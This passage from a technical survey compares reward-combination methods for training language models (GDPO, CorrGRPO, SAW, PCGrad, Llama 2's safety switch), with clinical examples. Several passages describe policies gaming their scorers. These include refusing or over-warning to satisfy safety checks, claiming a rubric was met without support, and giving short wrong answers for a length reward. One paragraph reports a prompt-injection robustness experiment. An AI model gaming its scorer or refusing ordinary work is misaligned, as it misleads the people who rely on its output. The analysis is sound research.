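|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
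| GRPO | 50.4 | 6.85 | 1.21 | 0.18 |
| CRPO | 52.4 | 9.28 | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| Imitation of a stronger model, then CRPO | 53.1 | 12.95 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

CRPO produced fewer hallucinations than GRPO but more than the untrained model. Much of the increase over the untrained model seems to come from making more claims overall, because the number of correct claims grew at about the same rate. Patients still see every invented claim, so a hospital should track the number of hallucinations as well as their ratio to correct claims. No human experts checked the judges' counts.

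### Guideline decision flows

A more demanding scorer compares the response's reasoning with an actual procedure. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) take this procedure from clinical guidelines. They define a *decision flow* as a sequence of conditions and actions that leads to a clinical decision. In one flow, the first condition is that a patient's lung cancer has come back after treatment, the second is that the patient is very frail, and the decision is supportive care.

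Guidelines complicate the scoring in two ways. Different flows can be valid for the same patient, so a scorer with one reference flow will mark down some correct reasoning. A valid flow may also end before it answers the question, for instance with ordering a test when the question is about treatment.

Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice cancer cases with annotated flows. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example responses, with reinforcement learning and their own method, GUIDER. Adherence is a language-model judge's rating of how well the flow matches the guideline, apparently rescaled from a score out of 5 to one out of 100.

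| Training | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitate answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitate answers, then GRPO on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitate answers and flows | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitate answers and flows, then GRPO on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Adding flows to the imitation data raised adherence by 18 points and lowered accuracy by 14. The loss of accuracy came from imitation, before any reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence that rewarding procedure damages accuracy. GRPO with both rewards then recovered 4 points of accuracy and hardly changed adherence. Bhatt and Zitnik say the effect on adherence was weak because GRPO can reward only the flows that the policy samples, and because the reward compared those flows with a single reference.

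GUIDER uses one model in two roles. As the policy, it writes a flow and an answer. As a *controller*, with a different prompt, it proposes alternative flows, and it learns this role by imitating the annotated ones. The reward for a response then takes five steps, shown here without a scaling constant:

1. The controller proposes several flows for the case, normally four.
2. Each proposal $m$ receives a coverage score $s_m$, the share of the annotated flow's steps that it contains.
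3. The scores become weights that add up to 1, $w_m \propto e^{s_m/0.2}$, so proposals with better coverage count for more.
4. The process reward measures how closely the policy's flow $\hat{z}$ resembles the proposals, $R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_m w_m s_m J(\hat{z}, z_m)$. The similarity $J$ is the number of words that two flows share, divided by the number of different words in both together.
5. A correct answer earns $1 + 0.2\,R_{\text{proc}}$, and a wrong one earns 0.

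Suppose there are two proposals, with coverage 1.0 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.92 and 0.08. Suppose also that the policy's flow has a similarity of 0.5 to the first and 0.8 to the second. The process reward is then 0.92 × 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.49, and a correct answer earns 1.10.

The process term can have a large effect even though it is small relative to the answer term, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When every sampled answer to a case is correct, rewards differ only because of the flows, and the division scales those differences up to the same scale as differences in correctness. When every answer is wrong, all rewards are 0 and GRPO provides no training signal about procedure from that case, although the controller's imitation training continues.

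The word-overlap measure is the weak part. It ignores order, so "check kidney function, then prescribe" and "prescribe, then check kidney function" count as identical. The coverage score ignores order too. The word-overlap measure also discards words of one or two letters, so "no active bleeding" and "active bleeding" have a similarity of 1, although the right treatment may depend on that difference. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge the opposite error, in which two equivalent flows score low because they use different words. Their adherence results don't depend on word overlap, since the judge had instructions to compare meaning and order, but no clinician evaluated the flows.

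Raising the number of proposals per case from one to four increased GUIDER's accuracy from 77.1 to 82.5 and its adherence from 70.2 to 73.5. Even with one proposal, GUIDER scored 17 points higher on adherence and about 1 point lower on accuracy than the model it started from, which had imitated answers only.

Bhatt and Zitnik also trained the same model with CRPO, and it scored 75.3 and 70.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger general model, scored 70.0 and 67.2 on MedGUIDE. On RealMedQA, a set of realistic clinical questions, it scored 2.8 out of 5 and GUIDER scored 1.9. Some of GUIDER's lead on MedGUIDE therefore probably comes from training on cases like those in the test.

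### Rubrics for single steps

A hospital without annotated flows can write a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no criteria for good work. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote one with clinicians for a model that searches medical literature before it answers. The criteria follow five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire relevant evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision.

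A judge model applies only the criteria that fit the current step. It checks the first step for a clear question, a search for relevance and the final answer for signs of review. Each step's score then becomes an advantage by comparison with other steps taken in similar circumstances, and training adds this to the usual advantage for a correct answer:

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\, A_{\text{process}}.$$

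The alternative is to add up the criteria over the whole response and give every step the same credit. A good search would then lose credit because the model later misread what it found. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on two small Qwen3 models, and report average accuracy over seven medical benchmarks:

| Reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
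| Plus rubric score for the whole response | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Plus rubric score for each step | 47.8 | 61.2 |

Nearly all the benefit came from crediting the right step. When the models had first imitated a stronger model's reasoning, the step-level rubric added less, 1.1 and 2.1 points over the answer reward alone, and the whole-response version lowered accuracy. In these experiments better procedure accompanied better answers, as one would hope when the procedure consists of finding and using evidence.

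The reasoning was still far from complete. On the criteria for assessing the decision, the larger model's score rose from 9.0 to 19.1 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues also concede that a model may learn to satisfy the rubric while still making unsupported claims. For example, it can write that a source "directly addresses this patient" whether or not the source does.

Their method of choosing criteria needs a change where errors are costly. They started with 26 criteria and automatically merged, rewrote or removed some until 15 remained, dropping any that more than 95% or less than 5% of the sample responses met. That makes sense for learning, since a criterion that nearly every response meets rarely distinguishes between them. But if 97 leaflets in 100 mention the signs of bleeding, the hospital most needs to find the other three, so it should keep that criterion as a separate check.

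### Asking before deciding

In a consultation, the policy must also decide what to ask and when to stop, whereas so far it has had all the patient's details from the start or could look up the literature. Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, using a 4-billion-parameter medical model and three simulated tasks: renewing prescriptions, diagnosing acute pain and choosing the dose of a blood thinner. The agent asks about one finding at a time and then commits to an action. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question. Because the simulator's rules are known, Murphy and Saenz could also calculate the best possible strategy.

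In one diagnostic case, the best strategy asks about four findings, orders emergency treatment and receives a reward of 0.83. The policy trained on outcomes alone most often asked one question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and received 0.17. Across three training runs, this policy asked an average of 1.8 questions per case, compared with 2.5 before training and 3.9 for the best strategy. Its average reward still rose from 0.251 to 0.285. On high-risk cases, its average reward fell from 0.160 to 0.098, though the test set had only two such cases.

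Murphy and Saenz then added a reward during training for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. This raised the average further to 0.313 on the original scale, which excludes the added reward. For moderately ill patients, who made up 35 of the 60 test cases, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible reward 67% of the time, up from 38%.

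The size of the bonus matters. In the dosing task, a useful question lowers entropy by about 0.33 and carries a penalty of 0.03. With a weight of 0.03, the bonus is 0.01, too little to offset the penalty. A weight of 0.1 gives a bonus of 0.033, which just offsets it. At 0.2, a question that lowers entropy this much earns a net reward of 0.036, even if the answer can't change the dose.

| Training | Questions per case | Cases with one question | Average reward | Average reward, high clot risk |
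|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| Outcome only | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| Bonus weight 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| Bonus weight 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| Bonus weight 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 |

The best strategy asks 2.77 questions on average, so Murphy and Saenz regard a weight of 0.1 as the best calibrated. Yet 62% of those dialogues stop after one question, which means the others must average more than five. The average looks right, although many individual consultations are probably too short or too long. Each of these runs used a single random seed, so small differences may be noise.

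The bonus has two flaws as a measure of procedure. Its sum over a dialogue equals the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end, so it gives no reward for repeating a question but also doesn't penalize asking the right questions in the wrong order. It also rewards information that is irrelevant to the decision. Murphy and Saenz suggest instead rewarding a question according to how likely it is to change the best action.

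Reinforcement learning can also undo a good procedure that a model has already learned. In the prescription task, the model first learned by imitation to ask 2.8 questions per case and earned a reward of 0.195 on high-risk patients. Outcome-only training then raised its overall reward from 0.318 to 0.431 but cut the questions to 1.3 per case and the high-risk reward to 0.032. Training with the uncertainty bonus did little better, with 1.6 questions per case and a high-risk reward of 0.043.

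All these studies of procedure are medical, so applying them to legal or emergency text is an extrapolation. Bhatt and Zitnik expect their approach to work wherever experts reason through conditional steps with several valid paths. A statutory notice often has only one valid sequence, which would make a rule-based check more useful there than in medicine. Every extra question delays an evacuation order, so the penalty of 0.03 per question would need to reflect the actual emergency.

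### Safety

A harm classifier takes a prompt and a response and returns a cost or a probability of harm. The cost model in Safe RLHF, which is trained on human comparisons, is one example. For the leaflet, the classifier also needs the patient's record as input, because "take your usual dose tonight" is harmless for most patients and dangerous for one who is bleeding. A classifier that checks only for harmful sentences will also miss omissions, so it could pass a leaflet that never mentions bleeding.

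A model can most easily satisfy a safety scorer by refusing or saying very little, as the model trained only on harmlessness did. A hospital can guard against this by including ordinary requests in the training prompts and counting each unnecessary refusal as a failure. A less obvious way to satisfy the scorer is to attach a warning to every sentence, which can make a text look careful but leave the one important warning hard to notice.

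Scoring what happens to the patient, as Murphy and Saenz do, avoids some of these problems. Each action in their simulations has a different value for each hidden condition, so a cautious action can score badly if the patient needed urgent treatment. But a score for one danger can still reward a policy for ignoring another. In the dosing task, the policy that asked the fewest questions earned the highest reward for patients at high risk of clots. When Murphy and Saenz inspected the outcome-only policy, which came second, they found that it chose aggressive treatment on little information. Strong blood thinning suits patients who are likely to clot but endangers those who are likely to bleed. The average reward over all patients barely changed, so it did not reveal the problem. A separate score for patients at high risk of bleeding would be the natural way to check for it.

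### Which conflicts remain

GUIDER beats every other version in its comparison on both accuracy and adherence, so following guidelines did not require the 14-point loss in accuracy that came from imitating flows. Training both roles together removed most of the conflict, and a scorer that accepted several valid flows improved both results further. Accuracy and adherence are still different qualities, since a model can reach the right answer by a bad route, but these experiments give no reason to expect that improving one will reduce the other. A correct instruction can also score poorly because its wording differs from the reference. That conflict comes entirely from the scorer, and a judge that compares the meaning of the two sentences removes it.

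Completeness conflicts with freedom from error. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a text with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and a text with twenty claims only 36%. These odds improve if the policy knows more, has better evidence to draw on, or has fewer things to cover in the leaflet. A better fact-checker will measure the odds more accurately but won't change them.

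Thoroughness and speed also conflict in a consultation. In the diagnostic task, the best strategy asks about only 4 of 18 findings, because the penalty for further questions outweighs their benefit. But the policies that stopped after one or two questions stopped too early, since the best strategy earns more under the same reward even after the penalty for its extra questions is subtracted.

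## Adding several rewards together during training

Once every objective has a scorer, the simplest way to train on all of them is to add the scores with fixed weights and run GRPO on the total. Rewards with equal weights can still influence the policy very unequally, because a reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary, how easily the policy can raise them and how closely they correlate with the other scores.

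### Scale and spread

Subtracting the group average from a weighted sum is the same as subtracting each reward's own average first and then adding. GRPO's advantage for response $i$ is therefore

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(\text{totals})}.$$

All the rewards share one denominator, so each reward affects the advantages in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation within the group. Suppose a judge rates fluency from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a pass-or-fail safety check has a standard deviation of 0.4. If both have a weight of 1, fluency affects the advantages five times as much as safety. If the fluency ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, safety would have twice as much effect as fluency.

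The shared denominator also hides how much better one response is than another. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA show this with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the worse response fails both checks and the better one passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better one passes both instead, the totals are 0 and 2. The standard deviation doubles along with the gap, from 0.7071 to 1.4142, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 in both cases.

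Their remedy is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which standardises each reward before adding. For response $j$ to prompt $i$:

1. Standardise each reward $k$ within the group of $G$ responses:

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k^{(i,1)},\dots,r_k^{(i,G)})}{\mathrm{std}(r_k^{(i,1)},\dots,r_k^{(i,G)})}.$$

2. Add the results with the chosen weights:

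$$A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)}.$$

3. Standardise again over the whole batch, meaning all responses to all prompts in the update:

$$\hat A^{(i,j)} = \frac{A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}}) + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Step 3 keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and without it some training runs failed to converge. In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.7071 after step 2, because the responses tie on one reward. Totals of 0 and 2 now give ±0.7071 for each reward, which adds up to ±1.4142.

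GDPO doesn't always distinguish between responses with the same total reward. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that each total 1, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and state that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. But the standardised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), so when the rewards are weighted equally, the scores cancel and all three advantages are zero.

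The scores for leaflets A to D cancel out here too. On each objective, the one draft that fails gets −1.5 and the other three get 0.5, however bad the failure is. Each draft fails on one objective, so its scores add up to zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. But the weights become easier to interpret. If safety has a weight of 2, draft D, which tells a bleeding patient to wait, gets a total of −1.5 and the others each get 0.5. With the same weight under GRPO, D ties with B and still scores higher than A.

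Standardising also gives rare differences a large weight. In a group of 16, a single response that fails the safety check gets −3.75 on safety, whereas if half the group fails, each failure gets only −0.97. This is useful for safety, but a response that scores 0.99 on fluency when the other fifteen score 1.00 also gets −3.75.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how such small differences can reverse a ranking. The same could happen with leaflets. Suppose four drafts score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on fluency, and only the first is safe. The first draft's normalized scores are −1.22 for fluency and 1.5 for safety, which add up to 0.28. The second's are 1.22 and −0.5, which add up to 0.72. The second draft therefore ranks above the only safe one because it scored 0.10 higher on fluency. GRPO on the plain totals would rank the safe draft first.

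### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. In tool calling, the policy must call the right software function with the right arguments. It receives 0 or 1 for format and between −3 and 3 for correctness. In mathematics, it receives 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. In programming, it receives a reward equal to the share of tests its code passes, a length reward and, in some runs, a reward for code that runs without errors.

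| Task and model size | Measure (%) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | Accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | Correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME mathematics, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over length | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
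| AIME mathematics, 7 billion | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over length | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| TACO programming, 7 billion, two rewards | Tests passed | 28.1 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| | Over length | 78.0 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| CodeContests programming, 7 billion, three rewards | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| | Over length | 83.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | Code with errors | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in four. It broke the length limit less often in all 15. On AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students, both methods left every model less accurate than before training, though the drop was mostly smaller with GDPO.

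Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler repair, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. In the two-response example, this gives advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, so it separates the two cases. But when they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on tool calling, it got the required format right 0% of the time.

The results show that GDPO can balance rewards of different scales. However, none of these tasks involves generating high-stakes text, and a program can check every reward exactly, whereas the scorers for a leaflet are often wrong. The results therefore don't show how GDPO behaves when one reward is a fallible judgement of harm.

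### Easy rewards and the conditioned reward

Standardising rewards puts them on the same scale, but some remain easier to earn than others. Writing less is much easier for a policy than solving harder problems. In the mathematics runs with the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about the first 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell.

Halving the weight on length barely changed the policy's behaviour in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. Using the 7-billion-parameter model, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-length answers on AIME changed by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

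Changing the reward itself worked better. A *conditioned reward* pays for the easy objective $k$ only when the harder objective $l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k = \mathbf{1}[\,r_l \ge t\,]\; r_k.$$

The first factor is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the mathematics runs, a short answer now earned the length reward only if it was also correct, so the policy could no longer increase its reward by producing short, wrong answers.

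| AIME, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy (%) | Over length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With GDPO, the conditioned reward raised accuracy above its level before training but also led to many more long answers. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects. Lowering the weight on the conditioned length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers.

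A hospital could count the rewards for fluency, accuracy and procedure only when a leaflet gets a perfect safety score. The leaflets' totals would become 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 0.8, and GRPO would give D an advantage of −1.48 and the others positive advantages. This penalizes D much more than any moderate weight does. It also makes a scorer's mistakes more harmful, because one false alarm removes nearly all of a good leaflet's reward. And if the policy rarely passes the safety check, it gets little guidance on anything else.

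### Correlated rewards

Adding two scores that measure almost the same thing counts it twice. If a hospital uses one scorer for readability and another for plain language, readability gets about twice the weight the hospital assigned it.

Correlation also affects GRPO's denominator. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts:

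$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_l R_l\Big) = \sum_l \sum_m \sigma_l\,\sigma_m\,\rho_{lm},$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of reward $l$, with any weight already included, and $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$. When rewards rise and fall together, the denominator grows and the advantages shrink. But rewards with large scales dominate this adjustment. In their example, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and a third is only weakly related to them, yet the third accounts for 91% of the variance because its scale is larger.

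CorrGRPO therefore drops the standard deviations and divides by the square root of the summed correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l (R_{l,i} - \bar R_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l\sum_m \rho_{lm}} + \epsilon}.$$

In the example, GRPO divides by 3.94 and CorrGRPO by 2.32, so CorrGRPO gives every response in the group 1.70 times the advantage that GRPO would. The numerator is the same, so the third reward still dominates the ranking, and two near-duplicate scorers still count double. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method preserves the direction of each prompt's update. It changes the influence of one prompt relative to another. For instance, when responses to a prompt differ only trivially, GRPO scales the differences up and CorrGRPO leaves them small, which may explain part of CorrGRPO's benefit.

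Some of the reported gains are large. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with seven programming rewards, and it solved 24.1% of problems from the collection that supplied the training data, compared with 15.8% under GRPO and 16.2% under GDPO. But the share of its programs that ran without errors stayed at 80.7%, whereas GRPO raised it to 85.5%.

Their security experiment is closer to the hospital's problem. An agent had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data it read, with one reward for each objective. On Agent Security Bench, which was not used in training, GRPO with the two rewards summed reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 64.8% to 30.0%. CorrGRPO, which changes the size of the updates, reduced it only to 59.8%. On a combined measure of usefulness and resistance to attack, the model scored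 42.0% before training, 31.4% after GRPO and 47.9% after CorrGRPO.

### Weights that change during training

A reward that matters early in training may have little left to teach later. He and colleagues track this with the *coefficient of variation*, a score's standard deviation divided by its mean. Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), recalculates the weights for every batch so that each reward's share matches its share of the coefficients:

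$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}.$$

Developers can apply these weights to the raw rewards in GRPO. In GDPO, they can multiply the weights by the number of rewards and apply them to the standardised rewards. Suppose 98% of leaflets pass the safety check and fluency averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The coefficients of variation are 0.14 for safety and 0.29 for fluency, so fluency gets two-thirds of the weight. If the judge gave the same fluency ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, the fluency coefficient would fall to 0.21. He and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to a score changes its coefficient in this way.

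In the tool-calling runs, the policy learned correctness before format, although format might seem easier. Adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 35.6% to 36.6% for the one with 3 billion. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, adding SAW raised the total score from 18.8 to 19.1 out of 20, but the same language-model judge supplied both the training rewards and the final scores.

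Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead ask how close each reward is to its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, starts from GDPO and multiplies each weight by a discount:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the batch's average score on reward $k$, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strong the discount is, and at $\gamma = 0$ the method is GDPO.

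On mathematics with a length reward, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 49.9% for SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$, compared with 42.6% for GDPO, 47.4% for SAW and 47.8% before training. SA-MRPO's responses averaged 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO and 2,212 before training, so part of its gain over GDPO came from allowing longer answers. Its accuracy figure comes from two training runs and has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so its lead over SAW may be due to chance.

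Such a discount is risky where errors are costly, because a safety score is usually close to its maximum. Suppose safety averages 0.98 and fluency 0.70, both prescribed weights are 1, and $\gamma = 1$. The discount reduces the weights to 0.02 and 0.30. A fluent but dangerous leaflet with standardised scores of −1.5 on safety and 0.5 on fluency then gets −0.03 + 0.15 = 0.12, so training encourages it. GDPO would give it −1.0. Wang and colleagues derive the exact value of $\gamma$ at which an advantage changes sign, and note that their method does not force the policy to preserve what it has already learned. A hospital could exempt safety from the discount.

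A noisy scorer can also make a mastered objective look unfinished by wrongly marking successful outputs as failures. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by randomly setting a share of the length rewards to zero. With 10% of these rewards zeroed, every method they tried either lost less than half a percentage point of correctness or gained slightly. With 30% zeroed, GDPO, which uses fixed weights, lost 5.9 points of a gain of roughly 10 to 12. The adaptive methods SAW and SA-MRPO lost 2.3 and 2.1 points, but DVAO, which is also adaptive, lost 10.2, nearly its whole gain. In these single runs, some adaptive weights handled noise better than fixed ones and others did worse.

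### When gradients conflict

All these methods combine the scores before computing an update. The alternative is to compute a separate update direction, or *gradient*, for each objective and then combine the directions. Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, and usefulness rises fastest along $g_u = (3, 0)$ while safety rises fastest along $g_s = (-1, 1)$.

Two gradients conflict when their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is negative, because a small step along one gradient then worsens the other objective. The inner product of (3, 0) and the safety gradient $g_s$ = (−1, 1) is 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3, so these two conflict. Their plain sum is (2, 1), whose inner product with $g_s$ is −1. A small update along the sum would therefore make the policy less safe, even though safety was one of the objectives.

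PCGrad, a method from 2020, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. For usefulness, the formula is

$$\tilde g_u = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\, g_s = (3,0) + \tfrac{3}{2}(-1,1) = (1.5,\,1.5).$$

The same formula turns the safety gradient into (0, 1). The new sum, (1.5, 2.5), has inner products of 4.5 and 1 with the original gradients, so a small step improves both objectives. If safety has priority, developers can correct only the other gradient. The sum is then (0.5, 2.5), and its inner product with $g_s$ is 2, the same as for $g_s$ alone. These guarantees hold only for a small step on the current batch, before the KL penalty and the optimiser alter the update.

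*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these corrections for conflicting gradients and adds a rule for gradients that agree. Even without a conflict, a gradient that is much longer than the other dominates the sum, so the rule uses a reference direction that partly evens out the lengths. For example, lengths of 9 and 1 can count as 3 and 1. The more closely the gradients align, the more the update moves towards this reference direction.

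They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions, with learned scorers for usefulness and harmlessness. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| With conflict correction only (PCGrad) | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| With length balancing only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
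| With both (ORPG) | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Nearly all the improvement over the plain sum came from balancing gradients that already agreed. The plain-sum and PCGrad runs had no recorded conflicts, so the small difference between them must be noise. Conflicts appeared late in training in the runs with balancing, and ORPG corrected 6.5% of its updates on average. For general instructions, the helpful answer is usually also the harmless one, but prompts that invite dangerous advice might produce more conflicts.

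Separate gradients also take more computation. He et al. found that a different gradient-based method for setting reward weights lengthened each training step by 159% to 189%, compared with less than 3% for SAW.

### Which results hold up elsewhere

The claim that GDPO improves on GRPO has had the most independent testing, because several of the later papers trained both as baselines.

| Study | Task and model size | GRPO | GDPO |
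|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5 billion (%) | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| | Tool calling, 3 billion (%) | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| | Summaries, 1.5 billion (out of 20) | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Programming, 0.5 billion (%) | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| | Programming, 1.5 billion (%) | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| | Programming, 3 billion (%) | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| | Programming, 7 billion (%) | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Fang and colleagues | Usefulness, 4 billion | 5.11 | 5.17 |
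| | Harmlessness, 4 billion | 6.41 | 6.44 |
| | Mathematics, 4 billion (%) | 60.7 | 59.3 |

GDPO is clearly ahead in some tests, level in others, and behind on tool calling with the larger model and on mathematics, where its answers were also shorter. Wang and colleagues report a wide lead for GDPO, 42.6% to 33.2%, but their GRPO run had an additional format reward and a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method. GDPO looks like a reasonable default with a modest, unreliable advantage. All these tests come from papers that propose rival methods, and the developers of those methods have little reason to tune GDPO carefully.

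SAW has one favourable outside test, Wang and colleagues' three runs, in which it was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than GDPO, again with longer answers. The evidence for CorrGRPO, SA-MRPO and ORPG comes from the teams that developed them. ORPG's lead in mathematics is especially hard to interpret because its length advantages applied only to correct answers, much like a conditioned reward, while the GRPO and GDPO runs rewarded short answers whether or not they were correct. Liu and colleagues found that halving a weight barely matters and that the conditioned reward helps on AIME, but both results come from experiments with a single 7-billion-parameter model.

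## Minimum scores, products and strict priorities

When the reward is a weighted sum of scores, a response can make up for failing on one objective by doing well on others, whatever the weights. Developers can limit this by using the lowest score as the reward or by multiplying the scores together.

At first, neither rule changes anything for the four leaflets. Each draft falls short on only one objective, so its lowest score and its product both equal its score on that objective, which is 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B, and 0.8 for C and D. These are the old totals minus 3, so GRPO's advantages are unchanged, and training still encourages the dangerous draft D as much as C.

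The fault is in the safety score, which is the share of a leaflet's instructions that are safe. Suppose the scorer instead rates each leaflet by its most dangerous instruction and gives D a 0. Suppose also that the policy writes another draft, F, which is safe but otherwise mediocre.

| Draft | Fluency | Accuracy | Procedure | Safety | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
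| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

The sum ranks D above F because D's three perfect scores make up for its dangerous advice. The minimum and the product both rank D last, but they place F differently. The minimum ties F with B because their worst scores are equal. Every shortfall lowers the product, so F scores far below B and barely above A.

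### Switching to the safety score

Meta used a cruder relative of the minimum for its Llama 2 chat models, which it describes in *Llama 2* (2023). One learned scorer rated helpfulness, $R_h$, and another rated safety, $R_s$. Meta also tagged prompts that might draw an unsafe response. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

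Meta then rescaled this score, subtracted a KL penalty and trained with PPO. If we apply the rule to the leaflets, using the average of the first three scores as helpfulness and assuming that the prompt has no tag, C scores 0.93, B 0.87, A 0.73, F 0.60 and D 0. But with its original safety score of 0.8, D would pass the threshold and rank first with 1.0.

Unlike a minimum, the rule gives safety no weight once the safety score reaches 0.15. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. The rule can even give a less safe response a higher reward. If the helpfulness score is only 0.05, the response gets 0.05 at a safety score of 0.16 but 0.14 at a safety score of 0.14. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a bare refusal can get the full reward.

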